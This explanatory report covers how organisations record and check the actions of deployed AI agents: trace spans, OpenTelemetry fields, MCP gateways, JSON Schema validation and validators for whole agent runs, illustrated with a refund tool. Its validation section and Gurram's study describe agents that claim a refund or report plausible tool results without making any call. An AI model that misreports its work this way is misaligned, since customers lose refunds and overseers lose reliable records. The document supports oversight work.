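# Trace logging and tool-call validation in the governance of deployed AI agents

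## How AI agents act, and where their actions can be recorded and checked

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to software tools. The model alone only takes in and produces text, but with tools it can query a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment, and use the result to choose its next step. Agent governance is the set of rules, decisions and checks an organisation uses to control what its agents may do and to answer for what they have done. In practice, much of this governance depends on records of each agent run (traces), software checks before an action takes effect, and a release process that links the agent's actions to an approved version.

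Companies are adopting AI agents faster than they are developing ways to govern them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 research studies, cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within two years, while 21% reported having a mature governance model for them. The companies rated their own maturity, so the 21% may well be too high.

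### The agent loop

For example, a shop's customer-service agent might have a tool called `issue_refund(order_id, amount, currency)`. A customer writes to ask for a $120 refund on order A-1047. Company rules allow the agent to make refunds below $200.

The ordinary software around the model is the harness. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, sets out the loop in five steps. In the refund case they go like this:

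1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. Each entry includes a schema, a machine-readable statement of the arguments the tool accepts.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that holds the name `issue_refund` and the arguments A-1047, 120 and USD. A separate field in the reply shows that the model stopped in order to call a tool.
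3. The harness reads the name and the arguments and runs the matching function, which contacts the shop's payment system.
4. The harness sends the model the whole conversation again, with the tool call and its result (say, a confirmation number) added at the end.
5. The model either makes another call, in which case the cycle repeats, or writes an ordinary reply to the customer, and the loop ends.

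A real run would probably begin with a call to look up the order, before any money moved. The resending in step 4 matters for record-keeping because the model has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Apart from what it learned in training, all the information it has at a given step arrives as input, and an organisation that runs its own harness can keep a copy of nearly all of that input.

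The model proposes the refund, and other software carries it out. In Anthropic's words, "The model never runs anything on its own." Sample code from Cohere, another model provider, also has the model generate tool calls and the application execute them. When the model outputs `issue_refund`, no money has moved yet. The harness, which is conventional code that programmers can read and test, can first record the request, check it against a rule, refer it to a member of staff, or decline to run it. None of these steps requires understanding what happened inside the model. If the harness declines, it returns an error as the tool's result, and the model continues from there.

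According to United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, institutions have to decide which tools an agent gets, which actions need approval, what its credentials can access, and how long to keep records of its sessions. The report treats these as governance decisions as well as operational ones. It also recommends evaluating the model and the harness together, because a strong model can perform badly in a harness that lacks scoped permissions or a way to recover from errors.

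The terminology is not settled. Some engineers call the instructions and tool descriptions the "scaffold" and use "harness" only for the code that runs the loop. Hugging Face records this usage and a broader one, in which the harness is everything in the agent except the model. The broader sense is more useful for governance because instructions and code both need approval.

### Where the record can be made

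An organisation controls what happens between the proposal and execution of a tool call only when its own code runs the tool. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request from the shop's application may then trigger several searches before a response comes back. The response lists what ran and what each search returned, and the shop can store that list. The shop usually cannot stop an individual search, because the search has finished by the time the list arrives, so its main decision is whether to enable the tool at all.

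Broad tools are far harder to govern than `issue_refund`, which has one function, three arguments and one effect. Anthropic also publishes a standard schema for a tool that runs shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A single call to this tool can delete a directory or start another program, and a log of the call contains the command but may not record everything the command did. Wang and colleagues describe AgentSight, a system that detects these effects directly from outside the agent, using probes in the operating system.

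Like the harness, a gateway can keep the record. A gateway is a service that calls pass through on their way from agents to tools. According to its specification, Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* checks each call against lists of allowed and denied tools, can hold a call for approval, limits the rate of calls and writes an audit entry. It then scans the tool's response for leaked credentials and for hidden instructions aimed at the model. The list of allowed tools is optional, and an empty list allows every tool, so the gateway restricts little until somebody configures it.

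A gateway can cover agents that different teams built, and its log does not depend on each team's harness, but that log holds less context. Its entry for the refund would show $120 against order A-1047, but the customer's message may never have passed through the gateway. Wang and colleagues found that most published logging methods work inside the agent's own software, a smaller group records at tool or gateway boundaries, and only a few combine the two. Records made outside the agent's software take extra work to match to the agent and task behind each call. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) noted in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the organisation running an agent learns more about how a tool affects the agent's behaviour, while the tool's provider learns more about the effects of the tool itself. An organisation that wants to check the harness's record of a refund against independent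 evidence needs both the harness's log and the gateway's, with an identifier that appears in each.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a tool written once work with agents from different makers. Its main software kits were downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP, a host application manages the conversation with the model and creates a client for each tool server. The client asks the server what tools it offers (`tools/list`) and sends it the calls the model has chosen (`tools/call`). The full conversation stays with the host by design (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*). For example, a refund server would receive the order number and the amount, but not the complaint that led to the refund.

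Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates what implementers must do from what they should do. Servers must validate all inputs and control access. Clients should show the inputs to the user before a call, ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and log tool use for audit, and a person should always be able to deny a call. Because logging and human approval are recommended rather than required, a product can conform to MCP without keeping an audit log. Approving calls by hand also becomes harder as their number grows. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, and one request often produces several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, may take separate calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store.

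The July release made gateways easier to build by putting the tool's name in a header, a short label on the outside of a web request. A gateway can now allow or refuse `issue_refund` without opening the message. The refund amount stays inside the message unless the server chooses to copy it into a header, which is allowed only for whole numbers, text and true/false values. A shop enforcing its $200 limit from headers alone would therefore have to state refunds in cents or as text. The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so two calls from one agent run reach the server as unrelated requests unless the harness adds an identifier that links them.

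### Before release, at the call, and afterwards

An organisation can act at three moments. The first is before release, when it decides whether the agent should have `issue_refund` at all, sets the limit at $200, and approves a specific model and its instructions. These decisions apply to every future customer, but the people making them don't know what those customers will write. Similarly, Chan and colleagues focused on deployed agents because testing before deployment does not account for how users and companies later connect a system to new tools or instruct it differently.

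The arguments are known when an agent calls a tool, so software can compare a $120 refund with a $200 limit and allow it. This check has to be immediate, which is why Chan and colleagues consider real-time monitoring most suitable for clear rules, such as limits on tools and caps on usage. They also note that some behaviour is a problem only in combination. Twenty refunds of $120 would each pass the $200 check, but together they would cost the shop $2,400.

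After a refund is paid, the organisation also knows the outcome and can compare cases and look for patterns, but the money has already gone. This review requires a record. Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring does not require storage, just as a messaging app can filter messages without archiving them. A shop could therefore check every refund perfectly but be unable to show that it had done so because it kept no records.

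Recording an agent's action is different from explaining it. Chan and colleagues distinguish explainability, which concerns whether one can understand why an AI system produced a particular output, from visibility, which is information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to produce detailed records of their activities automatically, which human agents do not do, but that current agents remain black boxes. Human oversight, a third concept, means that a person has the information, authority and time to notice what an agent is doing and to stop, correct or reverse it. Even a complete log provides very little oversight if nobody reads it until the end of the quarter.

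### Who reads the record

Five people might open the record of the $120 refund, each with a different purpose.

- The developer is looking for faults: which step failed, how long each one took, and what text the model had as input when it chose the call.
- The security officer suspects that somebody tricked the agent or misused its credentials. That takes a search in two directions, for everything this agent did and for every agent that touched order A-1047.
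- For the manager, single cases matter less than totals, such as the sum refunded each week and how often the agent ran into the $200 limit.
- The auditor needs proof that the $200 rule was in force that day and that software applied it to this refund, preferably from a record that the team running the agent could not edit.
- The customer wants to know what happened to the request and, if the agent turned it down, on what ground and who can look at it again.

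The five readers should not all get the same file. Chan and colleagues suggest varying both the number of records a reader can access and the level of detail, from summary statistics to records with names removed to fully identifiable records. Each reader would get the minimum the job requires. On that principle, the manager gets weekly totals, and the auditor gets identifiable records for the cases under review. The scheme suits the customer least well, because someone waiting for $120 may not understand a log entry that gives an engineer enough information.

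### Where these records come from

The developer's record is based on methods for tracing web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google followed a request across its machines. One web search could involve thousands of machines, and an engineer who knew that a search was slow often could not tell which service was at fault. Dapper gave each request an identifier and logged each piece of work as a timed "span" with a pointer to the span that caused it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* now apply this structure to agents. Two of Dapper's design choices worked well for studying performance but would cause problems in a refund dispute. Google kept only a sample of requests, having found that one in thousands was enough for many purposes, and for privacy it stored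 the names of operations but not their data. Under those settings, the record of order A-1047 would probably not exist, and if it did, it would not include the amount.

Security auditing has a longer history. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980), a study meant to improve one client's auditing, describes audit trails that the client compiled weekly or monthly, largely as a by-product of its accounting records. The Department of Defense (1985) made auditing a formal requirement in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*. Each entry had to identify the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* added that the records should be searchable by person or by object, and its example was finding every time John opened the nuclear reactor file. NIST (1997), the US standards institute, asked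 for enough information to establish "what events occurred and who (or what) caused them".

Several people and pieces of software can take part in a single action by an agent. The customer asked for the refund, the model chose the call, the harness ran it with the shop's credentials, and an employee had approved the release. A conventional log might well record only the account under which the harness runs.

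In an early proposal for bringing this tradition to AI agents, Chan and colleagues assessed identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that record an agent's inputs and outputs, in more detail where the risk is higher. They presented these as options to study and did not call for immediate adoption, partly because a log of what an agent does for somebody can amount to a log of that person's life. Two years later, Wang and colleagues found that published logging methods commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer record the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions behind an action. A log of the common kind would show when the shop paid $120 but not which rule allowed the payment.

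## What a trace is and what current standards put in it

A trace is the linked record of one agent run, from the request that started it to the last action. It consists of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a model call or a tool call. A span holds a name, a start time, an end time, a status and a set of named fields. It also holds identifiers for the trace, for itself and for its parent, the span that started it. The root span covers the whole run and has no parent.

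All the spans of a run share a trace identifier, and every span except the root has exactly one parent, so they form a tree. Software can rebuild the tree from records that arrive late, out of order or from different machines. It can also detect that a span with children is missing, because the children's records still identify it as their parent. The loss of a span without children leaves no sign in the remaining records, and tool calls are often spans of this kind.

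### The refund as a span tree

The $120 refund on order A-1047 might produce the seven spans below, all with the same trace identifier. Times are in seconds from the start of the run. The span identifiers are shortened from their real length of 16 characters.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start–end | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | `invoke_agent refund-agent` | 0.00–6.90 | agent version, conversation identifier |
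| b1 | a1 | `chat` + model name | 0.05–1.90 | model, token counts, reason for stopping |
| c1 | a1 | `execute_tool lookup_order` | 1.95–2.20 | tool name, call identifier |
| b2 | a1 | `chat` + model name | 2.25–4.05 | as for b1 |
| c2 | a1 | `execute_tool issue_refund` | 4.10–4.95 | tool name, call identifier |
| d1 | c2 | `POST` (web request to the payment system) | 4.20–4.85 | server address, response code |
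| b3 | a1 | `chat` + model name | 5.00–6.80 | as for b1 |

A developer can see from this table that the three model calls took 5.45 of the 6.90 seconds, and that the payment system accounted for 0.65 of the 0.85 seconds `issue_refund` needed. A manager or auditor would notice that the amount and the order number are missing. The record would look like this under the main standard's default settings.

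The parent column shows which operation started which, but not which data an operation used. Both tool calls have a1 as their parent, so the tree looks the same whether the model took the figure of $120 from the order record or from the customer's message. The source of the figure matters in a dispute because a customer can write any amount.

### Logs, metrics, audit records and provenance graphs

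Several other kinds of record overlap with traces, and products often mix them.

- A plain log is a series of separate entries in order of time. If the agent serves forty customers at once, their entries interleave, and nothing ties "refund issued" to the conversation behind it unless a programmer added an identifier.
- A metric is a number computed over many events, such as the total refunded today. It is cheap to keep and good for alarms, but nobody can get from the total back to order A-1047.
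- A security audit record states who did what to which object, and whether it succeeded. The organisation decides in advance which events need one, and a missing entry is a fault. Traces may cover only a sample of runs, as Dapper's did.
- A provenance graph links each piece of data to the data it came from. For the refund, it would have an arrow from the order record (or the customer's message) to the figure of $120. One result can have several sources, so the graph is usually not a tree.

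An organisation can compute metrics from traces, and it can build part of an audit record from them if it keeps every run and adds the missing fields. A provenance graph takes more work, because somebody has to record or infer how data moved between steps.

### What the OpenTelemetry conventions ask for

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies software and common formats for traces, metrics and logs. Its "semantic conventions" fix the names of operations and fields so that one query can search data from recording code written separately for different libraries and languages (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The span names in the refund table follow the conventions for generative AI.

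Each field has a requirement level. Recording software must always fill in Required fields, and must fill in Conditionally Required fields when a stated condition holds. It should fill in Recommended fields by default, and records Opt-In fields only when the organisation switches them on. The levels below come from OpenTelemetry's agent conventions and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, as they stood before moving to a new repository in 2026.

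| Level | `invoke_agent` (a whole run) | `execute_tool` (one tool call) |
|---|---|---|
| Required | operation name, model provider | operation name |
| Conditionally Required | error type after a failure; agent name, identifier and version, conversation identifier and model, where available | error type after a failure |
| Recommended | token counts, model settings, name of the model that answered, reason for stopping | tool name, type and description, call identifier |
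| Opt-In | messages sent to the model | arguments, result |

The tool call changes something in the world, but it has the shortest list of required fields. By the table, a successful `issue_refund` span could conform with a single field, which records only that some tool ran. In practice the span would also include the tool's name, because version 1.41 of the conventions requires it in the span's name, according to Greptime (2026), a database vendor's summary of the changes. The amount, the order number and the payment system's confirmation are all optional.

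The error field, which applies when the operation ends in an error, has a similar weakness. If the payment system returns an ordinary response with the text "refund declined", the tool has run without a fault. If the span doesn't capture the result, it could look just like the span for a successful refund.

Neither column has a field for the customer, the rule that allowed the refund, or an employee who approved it. The agent's version is free text, such as 1.0.0 or a date, and appears only if the application supplies it. An organisation can add its own fields to any span, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret them.

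### Why message content is off by default

OpenTelemetry advises recording software not to capture instructions, messages or model outputs unless the user opts in. Its reasons are storage cost, regulation, and the need to control access to user data separately from access to operational data. Tool arguments and results are also Opt-In, with a warning that they may be sensitive. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) adds two practical reasons: prompts can exceed the size limits of many tracing products, and a tracing vendor probably has looser access controls than the company's own database.

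The OpenTelemetry conventions describe three ways to handle content. The default is to record none. An organisation can also put content directly on the spans, which suits testing and other settings where volume is manageable and the privacy rules allow it. For production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content in a separate system with its own access controls and putting a reference to it on the span. For the refund, engineers could then see the timing of every call, while only the disputes team could open the customer's message.

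The documentation for the production pattern has only a to-do note where it should define a common format for these references, so two products that both follow the advice may be unable to read each other's references. OpenTelemetry also advises passing content to the upload code even when sampling will discard the span. A company that samples its traces could therefore have the customer's complaint but not the trace that shows what the agent did about it.

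If an organisation captures content, its trace records the refund's arguments twice. The model's output message contains the arguments the model proposed, and the `execute_tool` span contains the arguments the harness passed to the tool. These usually match, but they differ if the harness fills in a default currency or lowers an amount to a limit. Only a trace with both records can show whether the model or the harness set the final values.

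### Status at the end of 2026

The conventions for generative AI are not yet stable. Holloran reports that everything in their repository still had the status "Development" on 4 December 2026, which means that field names can change. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, that the project moved the conventions to that repository in June and had made no official release there by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice on the old page, directs readers to the new repository. In May, Greptime found no public timeline for a stable version.

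Some field names have already changed. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. The field that counts input tokens written to a provider's cache ends in `cache_creation.input_tokens` in the older documentation and in `cache_write.input_tokens` in Holloran's December post. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. OpenTelemetry tells existing recording software that follows version 1.36 or earlier to keep its old output until the user opts in to the new one. A company with two agents may therefore have old and new names in one database, and a search for the new name will miss the older agent's runs.

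Wang and colleagues note in their survey of agent logging that records with the same structure do not necessarily have the same meaning. Even a field with the same name can mean different things in two systems. The conventions define `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` as all input tokens, including those read from a cache. As Holloran explains, OpenAI's own count includes cached tokens, whereas Anthropic's `input_tokens` leaves them out and reports them separately. If a request has 10,000 input tokens and 9,000 of them come from the cache, software that copies each provider's number unchanged records 10,000 for OpenAI and 1,000 for Anthropic. Adding the cached tokens to Anthropic's number corrects this, but somebody has to know that the two counts differ.

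Implementations also differ in how they record retries. The conventions call for one model-call span to cover the whole operation, including automatic retries. Holloran warns that if a retry wrapper sits outside the span, a rejected request followed by a success looks like one fast call. Using one span for several attempts makes sense for measuring how long a user waited, but it would be a poor choice for payments, since an auditor needs to know whether the harness sent the refund request once or twice.

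Adapting each agent framework (a library for building agents) to the conventions is also slow. Engineers have to find where recording code can attach, map the framework's operations to the standard names, test the output, and repeat this as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this work, a program called Weaver checks the resulting data, and engineers review the plan and the code.

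Adoption is nonetheless moving faster than the standard. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic put OpenTelemetry trace export into public beta in October 2026. Developers can send traces from its model interface, hosted agents and software kits to monitoring tools they already use. An organisation that starts now should probably record which version of the conventions each agent uses, and keep that record for as long as it keeps the traces.

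### Following a call through MCP

A span tree breaks wherever a call passes to another system without its identifiers. This became a more pressing problem for MCP when its July 2026 release removed sessions. As a substitute, the May 2026 release candidate fixed the names of three fields that travel with a request (Model Context Protocol). `traceparent` carries the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier, `tracestate` carries data specific to a tracing product, and `baggage` carries any other labels the application passes along. Several software kits already sent such fields, but products from different makers can join their records only if they use the same names.

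In the refund run, the harness would put the identifier of span c2 in `traceparent`. The refund server would then create its own span with c2 as parent and pass the context on to the payment system. If all three systems send their spans to the same place, or to places that can exchange them, the shop sees all the spans in one tree.

Standardizing the names does not ensure that anyone uses them. A server that ignores `traceparent` starts a new trace, so the original trace does not show what happened inside that server. The caller also fills in `traceparent` as unsigned plain text, so the field helps match records when callers are honest but cannot prove which agent made a call.

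Other changes in the release candidate affect how a trace should be read:

- A server may ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. A prompt such as "Confirm refund of $120?" can therefore always be linked to the call that led to it.
- To deliver the answer, the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. A gateway would log two `issue_refund` requests for one confirmed refund, and a simple count of requests would give the wrong total.
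- Under an optional extension for long tasks, a server can reply to a call at once with a handle, and the client checks progress later. A span that closes when the handle arrives would show a finished call while the refund is still pending.

The release candidate also deprecated MCP's logging feature, which let a server send log messages to its client. The replacements are the standard error stream, for servers that run as local programs, and OpenTelemetry, for structured records. The feature keeps working in every version of the specification published within a year of the release, and removing it would take a separate proposal.

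Moving to OpenTelemetry makes engineering sense because one set of tools can then cover the agent, the server and the systems behind it. It does much less for accountability. Audit logging is still optional under MCP, and OpenTelemetry leaves out tool arguments by default. Neither requires a refund server to record the amount, the person on whose behalf the agent acted, or the rule that allowed the payment. An organisation that needs these facts has to write its own requirement into its contracts with tool providers.

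### What each capture point sees and misses

Software can record the refund inside the agent's code, at a gateway, or at the tool and the operating system beneath it.

| Capture point | Sees | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own code | the model's input and output, reasoning text the model exposes, agent version, proposed arguments | calls from code without recording, what happens inside the tool |
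| Gateway | every call routed through it, whichever team built the agent, and its own decision to allow or refuse | the conversation behind the call, calls that take another route |
| Tool or operating system | effects, such as a payment, a changed file or a new process | the request that led to the effect, unless an identifier arrives with the call |

Recording inside the code works only where programmers have attached it. OpenTelemetry notes that applications often run tools directly, and encourages developers to add spans by hand for calls that automatic recording does not cover. If nobody adds one for `issue_refund`, the trace shows two model calls with no refund between them. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, and the payment system's own records are a better check of whether a refund was issued.

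AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026), in *AgentTrace*, show how much a recorder inside the agent can collect. AgentTrace is a Python package that wraps the agent's public methods while it runs, so developers need not change the agent's logic. It writes three kinds of record:

- Operational records cover method calls, with a summary of the arguments, a summary of the result and the duration. A successful call produces one entry at the start and one at the end.
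- Cognitive records cover exchanges with the model: prompts, responses, and any plan or reasoning text that the package can find by looking for markers in the output.
- Contextual records cover traffic with outside systems such as web services, databases and file stores.

All three kinds of record include a unique identifier, the record type, the time, and the trace and span identifiers. For the refund, an investigator could move from the text the model wrote before the call, to the call itself, to the web request that reached the payment system. The name "cognitive" overstates what the second kind captures, because the package records text and cannot verify whether that text reflects what produced the call.

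Two design choices in AgentTrace suit debugging better than accountability. It summarises arguments, so whether the trace keeps a value such as "$120" depends on how the summary works. Logging failures also never stop the agent. If export to the tracing system fails, the package falls back to a local file. For a refund tool, an organisation might prefer to block each payment until its record is safely stored. AlSayyad and colleagues describe a design but report no experiment, so they have not measured how much the package slows an agent or how many events it misses.

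Wang and colleagues compare 16 logging approaches, including AgentTrace, on ten yes-or-no criteria that cover where each one records, what it records and how. An approach counts as recording inputs and results only if it keeps the content itself, not just identifiers, times and status. An `execute_tool` span under OpenTelemetry's defaults would fail that test. To count as recording permissions, an approach must store the information that determined whether the action was allowed, not just the agent's identity.

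The survey explains why permissions and reasoning are missing so often. Times, inputs and outputs can be observed as the software runs, but somebody has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. The survey also finds that hand-offs between agents, or between an agent and an outside service, are covered less consistently than steps within one agent. A trace has to preserve the link between the two ends of a hand-off as well as record each end. One approach in the survey, by Mishra and colleagues, does this through a shared gateway that stores the chain of delegation and the authorisation with each action.

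At the other extreme, AgentSight records at the operating-system level, with probes where programs encrypt their network traffic and where they make requests to the operating system. The probes can capture the text exchanged with the model and the commands that followed, even if the agent's developers added no logging. AlSayyad and colleagues object that such methods have little access to the agent's stated reasons, and so provide only a limited link between those reasons and what the computer did. For a tool like `issue_refund`, which takes effect on a payment company's servers, probes on the shop's machine would record only the outgoing request.

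### Which fields trace formats leave out

In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) compared six formats for agent traces. They wanted traces that engineers could replay to test how many agents a company's own model servers can support. The table shows how many of the six hold each kind of information.

| Information | Recorded explicitly | Incomplete or only inferable |
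|---|---|---|
| Token counts | 5 | 0 |
| Times | 5 | 0 |
| Structured messages | 2 | 1 |
| Tool calls | 2 | 1 |
| Links between an agent and its sub-agents | 1 | 1 |
| Tool definitions | 1 | 0 |
| Request settings, such as the output limit | 1 | 0 |
| Which request depended on which | 0 | 4 |

These formats serve load testing and training, and some leave out content on purpose. WEKA replaces message text with hashes (short codes computed from the text), and TraceLab removes users' original messages. Baseten covers an interface that has no tool calls. The counts therefore don't measure how often companies' production logs lack these fields. But they show that a file called an "agent trace" can lack tool calls, so a buyer of tracing software should ask what its traces include.

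Missing tool definitions matter because the definitions are part of the model's input. If the description of `issue_refund` changed in March from "refund an order" to "refund an order or a delivery fee", a trace of a February refund that omits the definition does not show which description the model received.

No format recorded dependencies between requests explicitly, so Gretz and colleagues had to infer them. If a request contains the output of an earlier model call, their software treats the request as dependent on that call. Otherwise, it links the request to the closest earlier call that had already finished. This is adequate for reproducing the load on a server, but in an investigation, a link based only on timing would be a guess and should be labelled as one in the record.

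Exgentic, which Gretz and colleagues extended for their own work, is the fullest of the six. It uses OpenTelemetry's model-call spans with all content capture turned on, and its public dataset holds 10,056 sessions with 241,674 model calls. One example span lists 487 tool definitions, 113,467 input tokens and 38 output tokens. The sessions come from benchmarks, and Gretz and colleagues note that capturing the full content of production traffic generally requires users' explicit consent.

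Exgentic still has gaps that would matter for the refund. It records tool calls and results in the model's messages and doesn't give tool executions their own spans, so the trace would contain the $120 and the confirmation number but not when the refund tool ran or how long it took. The released traces also leave out failed retries, and work handed to a sub-agent may appear only as an ordinary tool call. The comparison has no column for permissions, approvals or the user's identity, because they aren't needed to replay a workload.

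## When is a tool call valid? Form, meaning and effect

Even if a trace records the arguments of every refund call, somebody still has to decide whether each call was valid. A call is valid in form if its arguments fit the tool's schema, in meaning if they match what the customer asked for, and in effect if the right refund then exists in the payment system and the agent's reply describes it correctly. Form is the easiest to check because the software needs only the call and the schema. Checking meaning also requires the conversation, and checking effect requires the payment system's records.

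### A schema for the refund tool

MCP tools describe their arguments in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating what a piece of structured data may contain. A schema for `issue_refund` could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^A-[0-9]{4}$" },
    "amount":   { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0 },
    "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["USD", "EUR"] }
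  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `pattern` line requires the letter A, a hyphen and four digits. The amount must be a number above zero, and the currency must be one of the two listed. The `required` line makes all three arguments compulsory, and the line after it forbids any others. The shop could add its $200 limit to the schema, but a schema cannot express a limit that depends on who is asking, so permission needs a separate check.

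Here is how three faulty versions of the $120 refund on order A-1047 fare:

| What the agent does | Form | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool with the amount "120 dollars" | Fails: text instead of a number | Matches the request | No refund until the agent corrects the call |
| Calls the tool with order A-1074 | Passes | Fails: wrong order | A refund on the wrong order |
| Replies "refund issued" without calling the tool | No call to check | No call to check | No refund, and a false reply |

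The "120 dollars" call does little harm. Under MCP the server returns the validation error as the tool's result, and the harness should pass it to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal behind this rule, argues that models can then correct the call without human help. The trace would show a failed call followed by a successful one. This works well if the right value is already in the conversation, but otherwise an error about a missing `order_id` may lead the model to make up a number that fits the pattern.

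The server can catch some wrong order numbers from its own data. It could reject A-1074 if no such order exists, or if the customer paid only $85 for it. But if A-1074 is another customer's order for $150, and the server doesn't know which customer is asking, the call looks normal.

When the agent makes no call, the checks at the harness, the gateway and the server never run. If its reply claims a refund, the only evidence that the claim is false is that the payment system has no record of one.

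### Constrained output

Constrained output prevents errors of form instead of catching them afterwards. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If the schema requires a number after `"amount":`, for example, the software blocks a quotation mark because it would begin a piece of text. The finished call fits the schema, unless the model reaches its output limit partway through.

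Providers often call this feature "structured outputs". Model Context Protocol notes that the similarly named `structuredContent` field in a tool's result is unrelated because it holds data the server produces.

The constraint doesn't help the model pick the right order, since A-1074 fits the pattern as well as A-1047. It can also hide missing information. If the customer never gave an order number, an unconstrained model might write "unknown", which the validator would reject. A constrained model that has begun the call has to write something that fits the pattern. Tool designers can reduce this risk by making the field optional and having the tool return a request for the number when it is missing.

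### MCP's move to full JSON Schema

Model Context Protocol (2025) made the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema its default in November 2025, but tools could use only part of it. The July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) let tool schemas use the whole vocabulary, including alternatives, conditions and references to shared definitions. The refund schema could now accept either an order number or a payment reference but not both, or require a `reason` whenever the amount is above $100.

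Bugs were one motive for the change. Model Context Protocol cites a case in which schemas that used a reference but lacked the line `type: object` broke every tool on the server. It also cites OpenAPI, a standard for describing web interfaces, which replaced its own variant of JSON Schema with the full 2020-12 version.

Richer schemas also bring risks. The Model Context Protocol forbids software from automatically fetching parts of a schema from outside addresses, and advises limits on schema depth and validation time. Without the ban, whoever controls the outside address could change the rules for a refund after the shop had approved them.

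Tools can also declare a schema for their results. If a tool does, the server must return results that fit the schema, and clients should check that they do. The result schema for `issue_refund` could require a `status` of "completed", "pending" or "declined". Software could then detect a declined refund by checking `status` instead of interpreting a phrase in an apparently successful response.

How well all this works depends on the software between the schema and the model. Hungerford (2026), in *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, gave 24 recent models six tools whose schemas use the newer features, with 20 trials for each model and tool. Most models filled in most schemas correctly every time, and many of the exceptions came from providers:

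- Anthropic's interface and OpenAI's older chat interface refused any schema with a list of alternatives (`oneOf`) at its top level.
- Moonshot's own service refused a schema for fixed-length lists, although its Kimi K3 model handled the same schema on every trial when another company hosted it.
- Two Gemini 3.1 models returned an option's display title instead of its actual value, because Google's interface did not pass the values on.

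Hungerford also found that neither the TypeScript nor the Python software kit for MCP validates 2020-12 schemas faithfully unless the developer adds a suitable validator. Yet the documentation for the TypeScript kit, Model Context Protocol's *Schema libraries*, describes checking every call with a real JSON Schema validator. Both can be true if the default validator handles common keywords but mishandles newer ones. The shop can find out by sending its own server a few calls that should fail.

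The Agentic AI Foundation recommends treating agents like any other software client and enforcing such schemas at the edge of the network. This is sensible for the "120 dollars" call but would not help with A-1074.

### A validator for the whole run

To check meaning and effect, a validator needs the right call and the right result for comparison. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026), an independent researcher, used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools, most of which return the same result whenever they receive the same arguments. Thirteen agents worked on tasks with these tools. Gurram then re-scored 33,583 of their traces with a validator made of ordinary code. The validator has four checks, and a run is correct only if it passes every check that applies to it.

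| Check | What has to be true | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Every required call ran, in the required order | `lookup_order` ran, then `issue_refund` |
| Parameters | The values that ran match those the request calls for | A-1047, 120, USD |
| State | The changes made are exactly the ones required | One refund exists, on A-1047 |
| Answer | The reply contains the required values, and the right tool results support every value in it | The reply gives $120 and the real confirmation number |

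The validator depends on the simulator being reproducible. Gurram replayed all 10,396 logged results from successful calls to tools that keep no state, and the simulator reproduced every one, apart from forecast dates that depend on the day of the run. The test excluded the calendar tools because agents running at the same time shared one calendar.

In a further test, three people labelled 100 traces as correct or incorrect. The validator could score 85 of these, and it disagreed with the majority of the labellers on 18. The replayed results showed that the validator was right in 16 of the 18 cases, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight cases the agent had run no tool but described a plausible result, and the labellers had accepted it. The labellers' agreement with each other was high, but they could still be wrong because they had seen only a description of each task, not the correct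 values.

The benchmark's stored answer keys were less reliable than the labellers. In 360 of 945 tasks (38%), the stored sequence of correct calls contradicted the request the agent had received. For example, a key might name a different product or number of forecast days. Gurram therefore derived the expected calls from the requests. Scoring against the stored keys would have given an average accuracy of 27.5% instead of 46.8%.

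The table shows the percentage of runs that each scoring method counts as correct. Every method scores the same traces, 35 for o3-mini and 306 for each of the other models.

| Model | Validator | Text matching | Panel of three model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1 | 54.3 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3 | 71.2 | 34.0 |
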